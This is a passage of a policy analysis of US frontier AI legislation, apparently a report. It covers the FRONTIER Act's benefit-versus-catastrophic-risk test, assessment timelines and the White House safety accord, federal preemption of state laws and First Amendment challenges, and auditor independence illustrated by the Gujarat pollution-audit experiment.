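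A careless IVO would mainly risk losing its licence, because the bill shields licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, unless a victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that an IVO's willful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

### When benefits outweigh catastrophic risk

Under the bill, IVOs must treat mitigation as acceptable if it is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. No state frontier law contains a test like this, and the EU's Code of Practice lets each developer decide how much risk to accept but requires it to justify that decision.

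The simplest way to apply the test is to multiply the harm by its probability. Suppose an IVO values the benefits of Wrenfield's model at $10 billion and thinks the worst plausible outbreak would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance that it will materially contribute to such an outbreak is below 1 percent:

- At 0.5 percent, the expected harm is $5 billion, which is less than the benefits.
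- At 2 percent, the expected harm is $20 billion, which is more.

The hard part of this calculation is estimating the inputs. An assessor can use a trial of novices to estimate how much a model helps people write a plan for growing a microbe, but would still have to guess how many people would try, how many could carry out the plan in a laboratory, and how far the microbe would spread. Honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten, and in this example a factor of four separates a clear pass from a clear failure.

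The test also permits more risk from a more useful model. If the benefits were $100 billion instead of $10 billion, the model could have almost a 10 percent chance of causing the trillion-dollar outbreak and still pass. Many people would find that unacceptable, particularly because the benefits go mostly to the company and its customers, while anyone could die in an outbreak. The bill does not specify whose benefits count, or whether an assessor may weigh deaths more heavily when the victims gain nothing from the model.

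A second weakness is that the test compares totals. Suppose the risk is 0.5 percent and a $10 million filter would halve it, preventing $2.5 billion of expected harm. Any careful company would install the filter, but the model passes the test without it. Negligence law handles this better because courts commonly ask whether a further precaution would have cost less than the harm it would probably have prevented. An IVO could recommend the filter but could not honestly call the mitigation unacceptable without it.

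The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the test further, because it covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. A model likely to contribute to many separate attacks with 20 victims each would have no catastrophic risk to weigh against its benefits. The definition also excludes information that the public can already get, but only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model. Wrenfield could therefore excuse its model by pointing to a textbook that gives the same dangerous advice, but not by pointing to a competitor's chatbot.

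There are good reasons to consider benefits. A test based only on risk would treat a model that helps find new medicines the same way as one that writes advertisements. It would also leave out the harm to people when a useful model arrives late. A better rule might keep the comparison but cap the allowed risk regardless of benefit, and require any safeguard that costs much less than the harm it prevents. Under the July text, the IVO's plan and the Under Secretary's rules could partly supply these requirements, but the definition itself contains neither.

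### A calendar for one assessment

H.R. 9925 lapses in January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first. If the next Congress passed the same text on March 1, 2027, the rules for IVOs would be due by August 28. If the Under Secretary then licensed the first available IVO on January 15, 2028, existing very large developers would have until January 15, 2029, to retain one. By then Wrenfield would have grown enough to belong to that group.

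Its IVO finishes a report on June 1, 2029, and sends it to Wrenfield and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company cannot soften it first. The IVO concludes that the weapons trial was too small and recommends a new one with 250 people in each group. On July 25 the IVO learns that a new tool has made the model much better at planning laboratory work, and decides its June recommendations are no longer adequate. It has seven days to write a supplemental report, which it delivers on August 1.

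| Step | After the June 1 report | After the August 1 supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| Wrenfield tells the IVO what it has done or will do | By June 15 (14 days) | By August 8 (7 days) |
| The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is adequate | By June 22 (7 more days) | By August 15 (7 more days) |
| Wrenfield sends its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary | By July 1 (day 30) | By August 22 (day 21) |
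| Wrenfield publishes a summary and a redacted report | By July 1 (day 30) | No such duty |

The opinion dates assume that Wrenfield uses all the time it has to reply. If the IVO had instead concluded on July 25 that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have had to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary as soon as practicable and no later than July 28. The Secretary could then have considered an emergency order.

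The last row of the table shows a serious gap. Wrenfield's customers would read the June report by July 1 but might not learn in August that its recommendations no longer sufficed. The bill also exempts assessment reports and supporting materials held by the Under Secretary from the Freedom of Information Act, so a journalist could not use the Act to obtain the supplemental report. The public would normally have to wait for the next regular report, which could come as late as December.

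Officials would see much more than the public. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could demand the full report and its supporting materials, which Illinois officials have no explicit right to do. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the IVO's reports. Any of these officials who thought Wrenfield had blacked out too much could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions within 30 days.

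Nothing in this calendar has to happen before a release. Wrenfield could launch a new model on June 4, three days after a damning report, without breaking the bill's assessment rules. It could also launch the day after a favorable report, and the next report might not be due for six months. That is a long time in an industry where OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra about ten weeks after the first limited release of GPT-5.6.

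However, the IVO would monitor the company between reports, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, such as after a safety incident or a significant change to a model. These powers make the scheme faster than a yearly audit, but the developer still decides when to launch. Vietnam's AI law is stricter for the systems it classes as high-risk, which must undergo conformity assessment, audits and independent testing before deployment, according to Cooley.

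### If the developer refuses to fix the problem

The July bill gives the IVO a strong advisory role but is unclear about the developer's duty to act on its advice. Wrenfield must describe what it intends to do, and the IVO must say whether that is enough. If Wrenfield refused to run a larger trial, the IVO would declare the response inadequate, but Wrenfield would still meet every reporting deadline by sending that opinion to the Under Secretary on time.

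A developer that fails to retain an IVO, blocks the IVO's access, misses a report or misleads the Under Secretary faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. The bill does not list failure to reach an acceptable level of mitigation as a violation. It does tell the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might create a duty to fix some problems, but a court would have to decide how far those rules could go.

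Publicity would put some pressure on Wrenfield, and large customers might leave. The government could also order another assessment to check whether the company had made the recommended changes. An emergency order could force a change only if the risk was imminent. A company with poor safeguards but no imminent risk could therefore receive repeated bad reports and keep operating without fixing the problems.

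Representative Lori Trahan's revision of the bill addresses this problem by adding correction orders, which would let the government require a developer to fix deficiencies. An official could then order Wrenfield to run the larger trial without having to argue that a catastrophe was imminent. Targeted News Service reports that Trahan released a section-by-section summary on November 19, 2026, and said the full text would follow.

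This is probably the most important change to the assessment scheme, because it connects an assessor's findings to a legal duty. It would also make disputes more likely, because a developer facing a binding order, rather than a recommendation it can ignore, will question the IVO's methods, its estimate of the benefits and the size of the risk. The vague balancing test would then matter much more than it does in the July text, where the main result of failing it is an unfavorable report.

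### The White House accord

The voluntary promises came sooner than any federal law could. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's company. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists Musk's company as xAI, while later reports call it SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

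The two-page accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and attempts to hack outside systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls operate as intended and whether staff fix the problems they find;
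3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

On paper, the auditor must answer a better question than the one in Illinois, namely whether the controls work. A control can follow the company's framework exactly and still fail to stop anyone, so the auditor would have to test it. Wrenfield's auditor would need to attack the company's filters as well as confirm that it had installed them.

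But the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The September accord set no dates, but the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines on December 3, according to a December 6 report, *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance. Political Wire, quoting the news site Semafor, also describes the accord as nonbinding.

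The order of these deadlines is awkward because a company could hire its auditor a month before it had minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The company also writes those standards itself. Some signatories may need to change very little. Anthropic already has METR staff working inside the company, and OpenAI announced four outside assessors in November, although their separate assignments may not cover every control in the accord.

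The auditors have no deadline for finishing. They report to a committee of the company's own board, so the public may learn that a company has hired an auditor without learning what the auditor found.

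## Would federal law displace state verification rules?

As of December 5, 2026, no federal law had displaced the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois, and nobody appears to have sued to overturn them. President Trump ordered federal officials in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, but the lawsuits the Justice Department has backed so far concern other subjects, such as discrimination. Congress could do much more through the FRONTIER Act, which, as introduced in July 2026, would probably end most state duties to disclose catastrophic risks or hire auditors, though one word in the bill leaves real doubt about this. A revision announced in November would let states keep stricter rules.

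### How federal law displaces state law

The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Lawyers call the displacement of state law preemption, and it takes three forms.

**Express preemption** applies when Congress states in a statute which state laws must give way, and courts then have to interpret the wording. The federal statute on medical devices, for example, bars state requirements that differ from or add to federal ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr*, the Supreme Court let a patient sue under state law over a device that had come through the 510(k) route, because the FDA had only compared it with an older product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked a suit over a device that had gone through premarket approval, which involves closer federal review.

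**Field preemption** applies when federal regulation is so thorough that a court infers that Congress left no room for the states. In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), the Supreme Court held that federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety. The Court still let California halt new nuclear plants because the state's reason was economic.

**Conflict preemption** applies when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve.

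The last two forms of preemption give frontier developers little help at present, because Congress has passed no statute on frontier models that could occupy the field or that state law could obstruct. A narrow conflict is possible. If the Commerce Department used export controls to forbid Wrenfield, the fictional developer, from revealing how its model breaks into networks, no state could make Wrenfield publish the details. But SB 53 lets a developer redact what another law requires it to keep secret, which avoids most conflicts of this kind.

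An executive order cannot displace state law by itself. A president's authority must come from the Constitution or a statute, and the authority to direct federal employees does not include the authority to change the law for everyone else. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts obey an international judgment. An order can displace state law only if Congress has given the president or an agency the power to make binding rules on the subject.

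### The order of December 11, 2025

Executive Order 14365 therefore works through other people. It gave federal officials these tasks:

- The Attorney General was to create an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Secretary was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, including any that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
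- The Commerce Department was to deny states with onerous laws some of their federal broadband money, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.
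- White House advisers were to draft a law for Congress that would displace conflicting state laws but spare some subjects, including child safety and states' own use of AI.

Most of these steps have legal weaknesses. Congress sets the conditions on federal money, so a state that lost broadband funds could argue that the program's statute contains no condition about AI laws. The FCC regulates communications, and no statute clearly gives it power over AI models. The Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency cannot displace state law unless Congress has given it the power to do so. A Federal Trade Commission policy statement would explain to companies how the agency interprets the law, but it would not bind a court.

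The order can still influence states even if the federal government never wins a case. A legislature whose state depends on broadband grants may drop a bill rather than test in court whether the threat to withhold them is lawful.

The legislative recommendation of March 20, 2026 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

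### The lawsuits so far

The federal government's main intervention concerned a Colorado law that required developers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026) reports that xAI sued on April 9, 2026. According to *AI state legislation*, an online tracker, the Justice Department joined the suit, and a court order froze enforcement while the case continued. Colorado then replaced the law with a milder one, so the case produced no ruling on whether states may regulate AI in this way.

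In July, after Colorado had repealed its ban on algorithmic discrimination, the administration still singled out the ban in a federal proposal aimed at state AI laws (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

In August, the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). In November, the department created another AI task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026). The task force's stated job is to pursue misuse of AI, not to sue states.

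None of this litigation concerns a frontier AI law or an audit duty. One reason may be that the large developers already publish safety frameworks, so SB 53 requires little extra of them. The administration has also changed its position since December 2025. It asks developers for early access to their models, which would make it awkward to argue in court that a safety report is an unreasonable burden.

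### Interstate commerce

A company can also challenge a state law under the Constitution, even if no federal statute covers AI. Because the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, courts strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses. They can also strike down an even-handed law under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

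The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states produced nearly all the pork Californians ate. The Supreme Court rejected a Commerce Clause challenge to the ban. A state law does not violate that clause merely because companies elsewhere have to change how they work to sell in that state.

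That precedent helps the frontier laws considerably. SB 53 treats a developer in Texas the same as one in San Francisco, and its burden falls heavily on California's own companies. A challenger would have to show under *Pike* that the burden of writing a safety report far outweighs the benefit, which is hard when the possible benefit is avoiding mass casualties.

The argument would be stronger if state laws began to conflict. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rule requiring trucks to have curved mudguards, partly because Arkansas required straight ones, so a trucker driving through both states would have had to stop and change them. Wrenfield would face the same kind of conflict if Illinois required auditors to publish test methods that another state made developers keep secret. Current state laws differ mostly in their deadlines and filings,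 and a company can satisfy all of them by meeting the strictest.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment is a more serious threat, because it limits what a government can make a company say. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, points out that a duty to publish information about a product regulates the company's speech. How easily the duty survives depends on which test a court applies:

- Under the lenient test from *Zauderer* (1985), a state can require purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product if the duty is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome.
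- Under intermediate scrutiny, the state must show that the duty directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than it needs to.
- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the duty is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most laws fail.

The case to watch is *xAI v. Bonta*. It concerns California's AB 2013, which since January 2026 has required developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a model. As Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains, xAI wants strict scrutiny and California wants the lenient test. The trial court applied intermediate scrutiny and refused to block the law for now. The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, considered xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force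 AI companies to reveal their training data?*

A broad ruling for xAI could also undermine SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a nonprofit that filed a brief against xAI, told Transformer that the courts would probably favor California. A spokesperson for ARI also thought xAI was unlikely to win, but that a win would have very large consequences.

xAI also argues that AB 2013 takes its property by forcing it to reveal trade secrets, a claim that Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, traces to the Fifth Amendment. This would be a weaker argument against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets.

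On November 9, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. But it held that requiring companies to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or to publish a report on the financial risks they face from climate change, probably violated the First Amendment.

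A frontier transparency report contains both kinds of statement. "Five of twelve volunteers wrote a workable plan with the model's help" reports a measurement, as an emissions figure does, while "We judge the remaining risk acceptable" is a prediction about a disputed subject, like the climate-risk report. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court held that California probably could not make online businesses write reports assessing how their services might harm children, even though the reports went to the state instead of the public.

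California could distinguish SB 53 from these laws. Under SB 53, a developer reports on its own tests of its own product, chooses its own words and thresholds, and describes a danger to other people rather than to its investors. The state's interest in preventing a catastrophe is also among the strongest a state can have. But if a court disagreed, the state might still get the test results but lose the company's explanation of them, which an outsider would most want to challenge. Ninth Circuit decisions do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois.

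A compulsory audit should be easier to defend against a free-speech challenge than a compulsory report. Governments have long required companies to let examiners inspect their records, and handing over records is mostly conduct. A duty to publish a summary of the audit compels speech, so a court could strike it down and leave the audit in place, which would deprive the public of most of the benefit.

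The First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states. If a court held that no government may compel a company to publish a risk assessment, the FRONTIER Act's reporting requirement would be as vulnerable as California's.

### What Congress has proposed

In 2025, Congress came close to blocking nearly all state AI regulation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a proposed ten-year moratorium on state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that the moratorium had exceptions, including one for requirements that apply equally to comparable products without AI. ARI (2025) pointed out that it would have curbed laws like the RAISE Act, then still a bill, without replacing them with a federal framework.

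The moratorium was part of a budget bill, and Senate rules bar provisions unrelated to the budget from such bills. Senators therefore tied it to broadband funding. They later shortened it to five years, but on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Later proposals are narrower and offer federal rules in exchange.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | For how long |
|---|---|---|
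| Moratorium (2025, rejected) | Most laws that regulate AI | 10 years, then 5 in a compromise |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft, June 2026) | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model | 3 years |
| FRONTIER Act, section 9 (bill, July 2026) | "New substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | No end date |
| FRONTIER Act revision (summary, November 2026) | Laws less protective than the federal one | Depends on text not published by November 29 |

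Charlie Bullock of LawAI thinks courts would apply the June draft to more than the few frontier laws it seems to cover. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that judges would look at what a state law does in practice, whatever its wording. The precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding rules for slaughterhouses, so California banned the *sale* of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Supreme Court held that the sales ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses and struck it down as applied to them.

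By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid preemption under the June draft by regulating a model's release if developers could comply only by training the model differently. Bullock lists laws that the draft would almost certainly have displaced, including California's training-data law and a Texas law that bans developing AI in order to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have displaced chatbot laws that protect children. He calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but concludes that its preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

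The sponsors then rewrote the clause. The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft over preemption but supported the July bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from Rep. Trahan's office.

### What "new substantive obligations" could mean

Section 9 of the bill from the U.S. House of Representatives bars states from adopting or enforcing any rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subjects: the disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The bill never defines "new". The word could have any of these meanings:

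- **Later in time.** States could not add obligations once the act passed, but SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would stay in force.
- **Different in content.** States could not demand more than the federal act does, but could keep enforcing the same duties.
- **Created by a state.** States could impose no obligations of their own in these subjects, whatever their date or content.

The sponsors evidently meant to displace the existing laws. Their *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, says the clause is aimed at closely related state frontier laws and names all three. But judges start with the statute's text, which doesn't include the summary. A state would argue that Congress must have added "new" for a reason, ordinarily to protect existing laws. A developer would answer that the clause bars states from *enforcing* such laws as well as adopting them, which suggests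 that Congress had current laws in mind.

Even if "new" means later in time, Illinois's audit duty could be hard to classify. The state has already enacted it, but it starts only in January 2028. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, lawyers could argue about whether an obligation is new when a state enacts it or when a company first has to obey it.

The meaning of "substantive" is also uncertain. The word presumably excludes routine paperwork, such as New York's required filing that lists owners and addresses. But another part of section 9 lists registration among the state requirements the bill covers if they relate to mitigating catastrophic risk, and New York forbids large developers to operate without the filing.

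The clause may also reach well beyond frontier models. The federal duties apply only to frontier developers, but section 9 defines an AI developer as almost anyone who builds, trains or owns a model. Its description of incident reporting begins with "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and not all of these have to be catastrophic. The clause might therefore displace a state rule requiring makers of hospital software to report dangerous misdiagnoses, even though the federal bill would not require such reports. This fits ARI's warning that drafting problems could extend the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers.

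### Five state rules under section 9

SB 53's disclosure duties fall squarely within the first subject. They would survive if "new" means later in time and be displaced if it means created by a state. If it means different in content, a court would have to compare the two laws duty by duty. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents could stay, because the federal 72-hour deadline is already stricter. But a developer that earns $600 million a year and has spent only $800 million on AI in three years would owe California a safety framework and the federal government none, so California's duty would be new for that company. SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers would probably survive on any reading, because it doesn't concern the developer's disclosures, audits, or the developer's reports to the state.

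The bill's second subject includes audits of whether a developer complies with any requirement related to catastrophic risk. Illinois's yearly audit is one of these, so whether the bill would displace it also depends on the meaning of "new." If a court let the state duty continue, large developers might use one auditor for both the state and federal compliance audits, since the two are similar.

Suppose Oregon required a state agency's approval before any frontier model went on sale there. The bill covers state requirements to obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" as a condition of release, which closely describes a licence. Oregon's lawyers could argue that the provision concerns assessment by a "person" other than the developer, and that courts usually presume this word does not include a government. That argument would probably fail, because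 few approvals needed for release would come from anyone other than a government. The licence would also be new under any reading of the word.

If another state enacted a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, like the one New York repealed in March 2026, section 9 of the bill would probably not displace it. Section 9 would displace state rules on disclosure, auditing and incident reports, and a ban on release is none of these.

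A developer could still argue conflict preemption, claiming that Congress meant models to launch freely unless the Commerce Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, and that a state ban obstructs this plan. But the bill makes the Secretary's emergency power exclusive only among federal officials, which suggests that Congress left state powers intact. Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would leave less room for such a ban. According to the National Law Review, it would displace state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

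Suppose a state forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm in users under 18. The federal bill expressly preserves laws that protect minors from harm caused by AI, even if a company has to retrain its model to comply. A ban that also covered adults would lose that exemption but would still fall outside the three subjects. A duty to report each harmful conversation with an adult to the state would be less likely to survive, since it might count as incident reporting.

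| State rule | June draft | Section 9, as introduced | November revision, if the text matches the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's disclosures | Displaced | Probably displaced, depending on "new" | Survive where more protective |
| Illinois's audit | Displaced | Probably displaced, depending on "new" | Survives where more protective |
| Licence to release | Displaced | Very probably displaced | Probably survives |
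| Ban on unreasonably risky models | Probably displaced | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Child-safety rule for chatbots | Unclear if it requires retraining | Survives | Survives |

The July text would also let states keep enforcing general laws that do not target AI developers. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, under laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. If Wrenfield advertised its model as proved safe after an inconclusive weapons trial, a state could bring the same kind of case. States can use such suits to punish a false claim about a test, but not to make a company run the test or hire someone to check it.

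### From a ceiling to a floor

As introduced, Section 9 sets a ceiling on state law in its three subjects, at least for duties that count as new. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's November summary changes this to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal act would survive.

This removes most of the doubt about "new", but someone still has to decide which law is more protective. An audit every six months is stricter than one every year. A state rule that made Wrenfield publish exactly how its filters work would give the public more information, but it might also help attackers get around them. Federal rules on medical privacy have a similar floor, and they define in detail when a state law counts as more stringent. The FRONTIER Act would need a similar definition, or courts would have to work one out case by case.

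A floor also gives industry much less, because a company could still face a different strict rule in each state that wrote one. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that has campaigned for a single national standard, was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the July bill. Obernolte, who introduced that bill, had long sought preemption, which may help explain why he has not joined the revision.

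### If state duties end before federal ones begin

ARI objects that the July bill would displace state laws at once, while the federal system of private assessors would take years to build. The size of the resulting gap depends on the duty. Suppose again that Congress passed the July text on March 1, 2027, and that courts read it as displacing existing state laws.

| Duty | State rule | Federal rule | Gap |
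|---|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Ends March 1, 2027 | Due by March 1, 2028 | Up to a year |
| Hire a compliance auditor | Would have started January 1, 2028, in Illinois | Due by March 1, 2028 | Two months |
| Undergo an adequacy assessment | None | Perhaps January 2029, for very large developers | No duty lost, but no state could create one |

The year-long gap in safety framework rules matters most. On March 2, 2027, Wrenfield could drop its promise to add safeguards after a worrying test without penalty under any frontier law. Most developers would probably keep their frameworks, since customers expect them and the EU requires something similar. But a company under pressure to launch would be the most likely to take advantage of the gap, and the state laws exist largely to constrain such companies.

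States might also lose cases about violations that happened before March, because Section 9 stops them from enforcing a displaced law and does not say whether they may finish those cases.

Some of these gaps would last longer if the federal government were slow to act. The duty to publish a framework starts on a fixed date, but the minimum standards for its contents depend on an Under Secretary whose office the bill does not fund. Without those standards, the federal framework would resemble California's, and states could not add to it. The Under Secretary could also raise the spending threshold, which would exempt some companies from the federal duty, and it is unclear whether states could then regulate them again.

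Congress could avoid most of this by ending each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect. A three-year sunset like the June draft's would also help, because Congress would have to show that the federal system worked before renewing it.

### One rulebook or many

According to Ripon Advance, Obernolte's bill summary presents uniform standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. This argument is stronger for frontier models than for most products, because a developer trains one model and sells it everywhere. The strictest large state can then set the rule for people in other states, who never voted for its legislators. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the case for federal regulation strongest in model development, where the industry is national and the federal government is building unique expertise. But it did not see any state as about to set national policy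 for the whole industry, and it thought universal preemption was probably unnecessary.

Bullock also argues that the federal government has more capacity to regulate than the states. Illinois can require an audit, but it has far fewer experts to write detailed rules for auditors or supervise them. California cannot make xAI improve a framework that he calls barebones, because the company technically complies. A federal department with the power to set minimum standards would do better if it used that power. This is a good reason for Congress to pass a frontier law but a weaker reason to cancel the state ones, since federal experts could do the same work with SB 53 still in force.

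The best-known cost estimate comes from CCIA. Broadband Breakfast reports that the group's chief economist calculated in November 2025 that preemption would leave the federal budget about $600 billion better off over the years to 2035. Roughly $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. The estimate also covers all state AI laws, so it is almost no use for estimating what three states' frontier laws cost the handful of companies they cover.

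The number of bills is also misleading. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025. States enacted 131 of them, about 12 percent, and only a few of those regulate frontier developers.

No one seems to have independently measured what the frontier laws cost, but their common template suggests the cost is modest. Suppose a developer with $500 million in revenue needed ten full-time employees at $400,000 each to comply in all three states. It would spend $4 million a year, less than 1 percent of its revenue, and would need most of those employees under a single federal law anyway. Uniformity would save only the extra work that differences between states create. That work could grow quickly if twenty states each required a separate audit, and CSIS points to further frontier bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

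Supporters of state laws can point out that federal drafters have already borrowed from them. Bullock notes that the June draft copied some of its transparency rules almost word for word from California's SB 53, which would have been impossible if the moratorium had passed a year earlier and blocked that law. States have also corrected their own mistakes, as Colorado did when it replaced its discrimination law. A federal mistake would be harder to fix because Congress seldom passes AI laws. Bullock fears that broad preemption would lock in rules from 2026 while models keep improving.

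Some state officials want federal AI rules. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). Support for federal rules does not necessarily mean support for displacing state ones.

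The most promising compromise is probably what Bullock calls one-to-one preemption. Federal law would displace a state's audit rule only if it replaced that rule with a strong federal one, and the same would apply to transparency and incident-reporting rules. Developers would then deal with one auditor and one set of forms. The July text was close to this design, but it needed to define "new" clearly, cover only frontier models, and delay preemption until the federal duties took effect.

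## How can an auditor paid by the developer stay independent?

An auditor is more likely to report bad news if the audited company cannot choose it or set its fee, and if someone else may recheck its work. The best evidence for this comes from factories in India, where a package of such changes cut false pollution reports by about 80 percent. Under both Illinois's SB 315 and the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, the developer hires and pays its own examiner, and neither adopts that package.

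Suppose Wrenfield, the fictional developer whose weapons trial was too small, is choosing between two auditors. Both are competent and each charges $2 million a year, but one often calls small trials inadequate and the other usually accepts them. Wrenfield's managers have a launch date to meet, so they will probably hire the lenient one. The strict auditor then loses the work, and other audit firms learn that leniency wins clients, without anyone offering a bribe or falsifying anything.

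An auditor's payment should not depend on the audit's result. Brundage and colleagues argue that this rule is not enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on favorable findings. Access matters as much as money in AI. Transluce, for example, takes no fee from OpenAI, but it cannot study the company's unreleased models without permission.

### The Gujarat experiment

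The High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat created a system of pollution audits in 1996. Auditors visited each high-risk plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the state regulator. On paper the rules were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, the regulator could decertify teams that filed false reports, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

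But the plants chose and paid their auditors. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. For the lower fee, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of these plants, chosen at random, came under new rules:

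- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, then about $900, which covered the cost of the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges remeasured a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

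The engineers also made surprise back-checks at some plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the back-checks in both groups. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant. The back-checks found that 59 percent did.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
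| Particulate readings that back-checks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

False reporting fell sharply but did not stop. Auditors under the new rules still reported far too many readings just below the limit. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules. The improvement therefore came mostly from changed incentives, not from more honest firms joining the scheme.

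The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

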